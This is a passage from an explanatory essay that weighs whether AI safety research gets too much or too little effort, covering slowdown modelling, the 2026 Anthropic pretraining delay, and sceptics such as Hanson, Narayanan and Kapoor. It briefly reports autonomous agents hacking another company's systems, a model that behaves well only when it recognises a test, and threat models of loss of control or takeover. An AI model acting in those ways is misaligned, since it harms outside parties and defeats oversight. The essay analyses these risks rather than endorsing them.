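Those results all describe the same proportional reduction in danger. The probability of catastrophe is $1 - e^{-H}$, where $H$ is the total danger accumulated over the 18 months. Lowering the probability from 75 to 51 percent cuts $H$ by 49 percent, from 1.39 to 0.71. Lowering it from 25 to 14 percent also cuts $H$ by 49 percent. Someone who rejects the 75 percent figure can therefore still use the model to compare policies, if they accept its account of how safety research works.

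That account is also an assumption. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce the risk from 75 to 40 percent, which is one reading of the forecasters' example. No experiment shows that eight months of research would halve the danger from advanced AI.

The main case also assumes that the danger ends after the 18 months. If the danger continues at the same level and falls only as safety knowledge grows, the risk of catastrophe at full speed is 99.98 percent, and raising safety's share to about 14.5 percent lowers that risk only to 99.25 percent. In the model, regulation applies to a single company, and the model leaves out how rivals would react, which is the central problem in the race models.

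### The slowdown of 2026

In September 2026, Amodei called for companies to slow capability progress so that work on preventing harm could keep up. According to Fudenberg and Koh, other industry leaders soon voiced support, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. More than 1,300 people had signed an open letter asking the American government to help develop tools for pacing AI. Later that month, six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord to monitor their models and let independent auditors assess their controls, but the accord sets no minimum for safety research.

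Anthropic then slowed down on its own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect it better from theft. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling this a very substantial delay, because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A reader of that post added that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capability to safety.

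The AI Futures Project's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) called the essay a step in the right direction that does not go far enough. Postponing one training run by six weeks also need not delay the whole company by six weeks, let alone the industry, because other research can continue.

If dangerous systems arrived six weeks later, 600 technical safety researchers would gain 69 researcher-years before then. The gain would be much smaller if delaying one model barely delayed those systems. This estimate also excludes improvements to the delayed model itself. If Anthropic used the time to make that model better aligned and harder to steal, the delay could be much more valuable than the extra research time alone.

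Lifland also disagrees with Amodei about how much time the world needs. Amodei opposes a general pause and thinks it is possible to build AI safely. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, more than any American lead over China could provide. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international agreement.

### When slowing down can replace more research

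Suppose dangerous systems will arrive in three years and 600 people work on safety. A one-year delay would add 600 researcher-years, as many as 200 more people hired now would add over the three years. The delay may be more valuable, because it gives experienced researchers more time to work, including on experiments that must be done in sequence. A delay helps most when a field is short of mentors, since donors can't quickly increase their number.

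Slowing down is a poor substitute if little useful research happens in the meantime. In Gan's model, some danger comes from each step up in capability, and some from every month that a powerful model is in use. A slower company takes the same steps but spends more months at each level, so delay reduces the total danger only if the extra research outweighs the longer exposure. In the main case, delay helps as long as safety research is at least 16 percent as productive as Gan assumes. At 16 percent, halving the danger at the starting share would take about four years.

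The case for slowing capability research is stronger if most safety learning doesn't depend on chips, for example because researchers need time to think or governments need time to write rules. Extra computing power then adds little to safety learning because most of what remains to be learned just takes time. In Gan's model, if nine-tenths of safety learning needs no dedicated chips, slowing capability research is better even when customers could use all the chips it frees.

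Rivals limit how long one country can pause AI development. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped, because Chinese companies learn much from American models. A year's slowdown could increase the danger if it left a less careful developer in the lead. A company that stores up computing power during a pause can also advance very quickly afterwards.

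The AI Futures Project and Gan disagree about when a slowdown does the most good. The AI Futures Project would slow down late, when the systems are most dangerous and AI can do much of the safety research. In Gan's calculations, cuts to capability research mostly come early, because early safety findings reduce all later danger and the models in use are still fairly safe. Gan's main case assumes that a month of safety research achieves as much early in the 18 months as late. If more capable AI makes safety researchers far more productive, the case for slowing down late is much stronger.

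## Who thinks the effort is sufficient, excessive or misdirected?

Some people doubt that the world needs much more AI safety research. They argue that the danger is too remote to study yet, that focusing on it distracts from harms AI already causes, that donors and companies have exaggerated it, or that the money goes to the wrong topics.

### The case for waiting

The economist Robin Hanson accepts that AI will eventually deserve a fair amount of effort, but he objects to spending much of it, or building a research field, until shortly before the work is needed. In a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said people will know more about the problem later, and money saved now will pay for more work then. He compared early safety research to asking people in the year 1000 to prepare for nuclear war or social media addiction.

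Hanson makes an exception for sudden breakthroughs. If human-level AI will arrive in a single leap, after 200 years on average, and the leap is equally likely in every year, the chance of it coming next year is 0.5 percent. Hanson called that "pretty high" and a reason to start early. The chance over ten years is about 5 percent. But he expects AI to advance through many small improvements, as locomotives did. A technology two centuries away might then arrive 10 percent early or late, but almost certainly not in the next decade.

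*Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, a 2022 post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, explains why gradual progress worries him little. If an AI that schedules taxis stopped sending them to passengers, the taxi firm would notice and replace it. An AI in charge of a company or an army could do more damage, but people already live with the risk of coups by managers and generals. Hanson doesn't feel especially threatened when someone else loses control of their firm. Where bystanders could get hurt, as with cars or nuclear power stations, he thinks liability insurance is enough.

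One reader replied, in *Linkpost Robin Hanson Why Not Wait On AI Risk*, that many people who expect smooth progress, including the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, still fear an AI takeover. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that in September 2026 Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon. Evan Hubinger, who leads safety work at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10 percent, according to The News International's *Can we really prevent an AI extinction event?* (2026). The AI critic Gary Marcus considers such scenarios absurd. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he grants that a former employee's warning showed what people at AI companies think, but says that some of it was speculation. The insiders'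 statements are good evidence that they are worried but much weaker evidence that their probabilities are right.

Events have weakened several of Hanson's premises. In 2019 he said human-level AI was at least a century away, and Bergal (2019), who took part in the interview, thought this explained much of his disagreement with people who worry about AI risk. A century now looks far too long. Models already choose some AI experiments more efficiently than the best human experts. Researchers can also now study advanced systems instead of guessing what they will look like. By Hanson's own rule about when to build a field, it is now time to build this one.

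His claim that one firm's loss of control is mostly its own problem has also become harder to defend. Barrett (2026) recounts in *Making Sense of AI Dread?* how swarms of autonomous agents made by OpenAI hacked into another company's systems in July 2026. Insurance could cover damage on that scale, but not a disaster that costs more than any insurer could pay.

Hanson's best prediction was that concrete signs of trouble would appear before it was too late. The July hack was such a sign, and it did no irreversible harm. But such signs help only if people hear of them, and LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that similar incidents could go unreported. It mentions two others, from May and June 2026, that came to light only later. A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test would also give less warning than Hanson expects.

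He also worried that if people raised the alarm early, the public would dismiss the danger as scaremongering by the time it became urgent. There is little sign of this so far, and most Americans now say AI is developing too fast.

Hanson also thinks that far too many of the people who think seriously about the future focus on AI. He would divide them among scenarios roughly in proportion to how likely each is, with some extra people for scenarios with extreme consequences. Under the logarithmic rule, this division is nearly optimal, but the extra has to be proportional to the harm. Hanson gives AI little extra because he doubts that it would destroy much more value than other futures would. Anyone who thinks AI could cause extinction will reject that premise, even if they accept his rule.

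Other critics expect people to stop the danger before it becomes serious. The psychologist Steven Pinker's answer to an all-powerful doomsday computer is "don't build one." Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, agree that people will have chances to intervene. But they doubt that later interventions, such as cutting off a superintelligent system's resources or shutting it down, would work against something much better than people at planning and persuasion. Earlier interventions are more promising, but companies in a race have reasons to skip them.

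### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, hold the most influential sceptical view. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which Columbia University's Knight Institute published in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet. A "normal" technology in this sense can transform society, but people keep control of it. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan says he expects AI's transformative effects to unfold over decades, and writes of catastrophic risks that "we have work to do but we're on track."

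The slow pace is central to their argument. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Narayanan, the researcher Ajeya Cotra summarises his reasoning. A self-driving car or a program that books travel has to fail in real conditions before its makers can fix it. Collecting those failures takes time, and customers may not want to be test subjects, so society has years to adapt. According to a legal scholar's review in Jotwell, the argument implies that whatever people do today to prepare for superintelligence will turn out to have been misdirected.

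Narayanan and Kapoor object mainly to drastic regulation, though. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes them as calling for "reducing uncertainty as a first-rate policy goal", and reducing uncertainty about AI requires research. They want society to become more resilient, meaning better able to absorb unforeseen shocks. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) extend this advice from catastrophes to more diffuse harms. Someone could agree with all of this and still want a larger research budget.

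They have kept to this position in 2026. Their May essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, opposes measures such as restricting which models companies may release. As Downes summarises it, such measures restrict people because of harms that have not happened, limit the liberty of people who aren't directly responsible for them, and bypass normal government. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote at the ICML conference, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework is correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity", and that he isn't losing sleep over AI systems that improve themselves.

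Critics mostly dispute the prediction that AI will be adopted slowly. Companies need specialists to help them adopt computers, but Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* argues that a sufficiently capable AI could do that work itself, including planning the staff training. The same post still calls regulation a very strong reason to expect delay. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035, but considers the labour market the wrong thing to ask about.

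Slow adoption gives workers and businesses time to adjust, but it offers much less protection against misuse or loss of control. The agents in the July hack belonged to the company that had made them, so there was no customer whose caution could have prevented it. Criminals and state-backed groups have also tried to use Anthropic's models to design bombs and pathogens, according to a company report that Barrett describes. Both examples support the call for better defences, though neither shows that humans will permanently lose control of AI.

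The speed limit is weakest inside AI companies, where software experiments can give results within hours. If AI takes over more of that research, its abilities could improve quickly even while hospitals and banks adopt it slowly. Narayanan's framework depends on whether such a jump happens, so its implications for research funding depend on how likely the jump is. *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* claims that a reasonable person should give superintelligence at least a 1 percent chance of arriving within five years, and that this is enough to justify preparing. A commenter replied that superintelligence could arrive in any of many decades, so each one deserves only a tiny probability. That reasoning leaves out how much AI has improved, though it would be a sensible starting point for someone who knew nothing about current AI.

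### Does extinction crowd out present harms?

Some critics consider the focus on extinction a distraction. In September 2026, Lennard (2026) wrote in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that presenting people with a choice between AI apocalypse and AI redemption encourages them to ignore data centres and weapons while executives get rich. The journal *Nature* and the researcher Timnit Gebru had made similar arguments in 2023.

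Swoboda and colleagues broke the argument into two premises, that talk of existential risk has four effects and that, if it has them, it distracts from the harms AI causes today. They then asked whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

| Claimed effect | Reply |
|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation |
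| Executives dominate the policy debate and call for self-regulation | Executives are powerful in many industries, where they usually play risks down |
| Companies steer public debate towards future risks | Companies also respond to present harms, and frightening politicians is a risky way to avoid regulation |
| Politicians write laws about future AI | California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk |

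Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the evidence mostly doesn't support the argument, though they admit some trade-offs exist. For example, removing biased material from training data may be a good way to reduce present harms but do little to prevent a takeover. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. Their replies rest on a handful of examples, mostly from 2024.

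The best test comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), who ran three online survey experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total, for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten all the headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in writing would not affect the answers.

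Participants then rated what AI could cause, how likely it was within ten years, and how much it would matter. The table shows how the ratings of people who had read about existential risk differed from the control group's.

| Rating | Scale | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's ability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | +0.12 |
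| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If the distraction argument were right, the figures in the last three rows should be negative, but only one is. That drop of 0.42, in the second experiment, just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. Both increases in the first row passed the threshold, as did the 0.18. In every group, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

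This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people care less about bias or job losses, at least straight away. But the experiments measured public concern, not research budgets. People can worry about two dangers at once, but a doctoral student who spends a year on interpretability can't spend that year on biased hiring software. The experiments also didn't test the effect of years of news coverage, either on the public or on editors, legislators and donors.

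*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* treats the results as refuting the claim that existential risk distracts from immediate harms. That conclusion goes too far for research funding. A proper test would check whether grants and academic jobs in AI ethics grew more slowly where funding for existential risk grew faster. Whether one displaces the other probably depends on the funder. Coefficient Giving compares AI safety with causes such as global health, so its AI money might otherwise have gone to malaria rather than algorithmic bias. A university with one post to fill, or a science agency with a fixed AI budget, does have to choose between existential risk and AI ethics.

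Campaigners have a separate reason to talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that messages about extinction have not mobilised the public for long, and that concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. These findings are useful for persuading people but have no bearing on which research would reduce the danger.

### The charge of influence

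Some critics accuse AI companies of promoting the idea that AI is dangerous. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, an article for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) contrasts AI companies with tobacco companies, which from 1953 responded to evidence of harm by calling for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives instead point to enormous future dangers, which makes present harms look small and suggests that only the companies can manage the technology.

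The evidence is mostly about timing. European Commission documents from 2021 did not list the collapse of society among AI's risks. In March 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI law, Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them observed it. That September, the Commission's president repeated a warning about extinction and praised the companies' voluntary rules. She later pushed to weaken much of the law.

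This sequence fits the charge, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT's release in late 2022 alarmed many people at once. Kayser-Bril thinks a secret plan is unlikely and suspects that executives saw the story's power and used it. Barrett similarly calls their warnings a misdirection. Executives could have such a motive and still be honestly concerned. The technology analyst Ben Thompson says in *Frontier Overhangs* (2026) that the companies' calls for a slower pace may be sincere and would also suit them strategically.

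David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, makes nearly the opposite accusation, that rich donors have manufactured public distrust of AI to restrict the industry. He drew on Weiss-Blatt's research, which describes the donors' network as top-down. Roytburg (2025) reports in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Sacks also cited a poll in which 83 percent of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 percent in the United States.

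The poll is weak support because the two countries differ in many ways besides donations. Coefficient Giving replied that leaders across the political spectrum share its view that AI poses some unprecedented risks, and that much of its work focuses on technology and science because they have greatly improved human well-being. Matthew Adelstein, who writes about effective altruism, said that the network is more fragmented than Sacks believes, and that most people fear cheating, bias and job losses rather than the extinction that donors talk about. Hoes and Gilardi's results support his point about public fears. Headlines about existential risk made their participants more concerned about it, so publicity has some effect, but the participants' main worries were about other things.

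More than half of this year's expected philanthropic funding comes from one organisation, so if its staff misjudge a topic, much of the field will share the mistake. Hanson complains that far more money is available to advocates than to sceptics. If he is right, readers will find more polished arguments for the danger than against it, whichever side is right. Donors could reduce this problem by paying critics to examine the research they fund.

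But none of this shows whether the total is too large or too small. As Adelstein told Roytburg, wealthy people's agreement that a risk is serious is no argument against it. Nor does their agreement show that the risk is serious. Whatever motives people in the debate have, judging the total still requires estimating how likely the danger is and how much one more researcher would reduce it.

### Is the mix of topics wrong?

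A critic can accept the size of the AI safety budget and still object to how the field divides it. In September 2026, after a former OpenAI and Anthropic employee's warning about extinction spread widely, Kapoor and Narayanan argued that AI safety can't depend on alignment alone. According to The News International, they proposed three further layers of protection. Developers should confine and monitor their systems in case alignment fails, organisations should use AI to detect and block attacks, and governments should help power grids, hospitals and other essential services recover from attacks that succeed.

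These layers matter because alignment doesn't stop a criminal from using an obedient model. They also depend less on predicting how future systems will work. A hospital with good backups, for example, can recover from a cyberattack whether a person or an AI system launched it.

Others would put more into governance. *Radical Optionality* argues that transformative AI may arrive within ten years and that governments need years to build the expertise to oversee it, so they can't wait for the capabilities to appear. This is also a reply to Hanson, because preparing takes years even if nobody yet knows the details. Lifland reaches a similar conclusion because he doubts that anyone is just a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence with high confidence, even with AI's help. If he is right, research on how countries could agree to slow AI development, and check that others were doing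 so, may give alignment researchers time they need.

The economist Daron Acemoglu suggests in Gans (2026), *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, that companies may be building "distorted intelligence" instead of superintelligence, and says that the right regulation depends on which one they are building. If he is right, researchers should pay more attention to how today's training methods produce bad behaviour, and less to systems that outthink people at everything.

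Swoboda and colleagues examine a more radical proposal, which they call the argument from human frailty. It holds that AI can threaten humanity only when people are careless, greedy or malicious. On this view, we already have good reasons to limit those failings, so we have little need to spend much on studying an AI takeover. They reply that society can both limit the failings and study takeover, and that someone has to study takeover scenarios to learn which failings matter most. Careful people can also create a danger if separate groups publish advances that are harmless alone but dangerous in combination.

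There are reasonable arguments for the present mix. Much technical work supports the other layers, because regulators need reliable tests and companies that monitor their systems need to know what to look for. Machine-learning researchers may also be far more productive at interpretability than at diplomacy. Governance gets more effort than conference papers suggest, since more than two-fifths of the staff at safety organisations are non-technical. Hospitals, banks and public health agencies already spend heavily on their own protection, whereas few organisations outside the field have a reason to study whether future AI systems will deceive people.

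That defence works better for broad categories than for individual topics. In the 2025 tally, organisations that specialise in interpretability had about 11 times as many people as those that specialise in control. Under the logarithmic rule, the next researcher does more good on control unless interpretability is more than 11 times as important and tractable. The real gap is smaller, because the tally gave each organisation a single category, but few people would claim an elevenfold difference with confidence. The same reasoning favours technical problems whose solutions are hard to check, if AI will soon do most of the research on those that are easier to check.

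### The factual beliefs that separate the camps

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson asks whether AI is normal. The view that AI is normal covers several beliefs that people can hold separately.

| Question | Those who want much more safety research tend to say | Critics tend to say |
|---|---|---|
| How soon could AI do most human work? | Perhaps within a few years | Decades or longer |
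| Could its abilities improve faster than people can respond? | Yes, especially if AI does the research | No, problems will appear gradually |
| Could one developer's failure endanger everyone? | Yes | Competition, insurance and defences would contain it |
| Will today's research apply to later systems? | Much of it will | Most of it will miss the target |
| Does work on extinction take resources from present harms? | Rarely | Often |
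| Can better defences make up for failed alignment? | Only against weaker systems | To a large extent |

Answers to the first four questions tend to go together. Someone who expects slow progress will usually also expect more warnings, more time to build defences and less benefit from research done today. This helps explain why Narayanan and Kapoor find it hard to identify a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*, a forecast of very rapid progress. Answers to the last two questions are more independent. A person may expect superintelligence soon and still think that the field spends too much on alignment and too little on international agreements.

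Evidence could change some of these beliefs. Hanson said in 2019 that examples of single innovations that greatly improved a system's performance could change his view of intelligence, and he suggested tracking how quickly machines take over American jobs. A discontinuity would change Narayanan's view. On the other side, there would be good reason to lower the estimate of the danger if companies gave AI agents much more freedom for several years, looked hard for hidden failures and found few.
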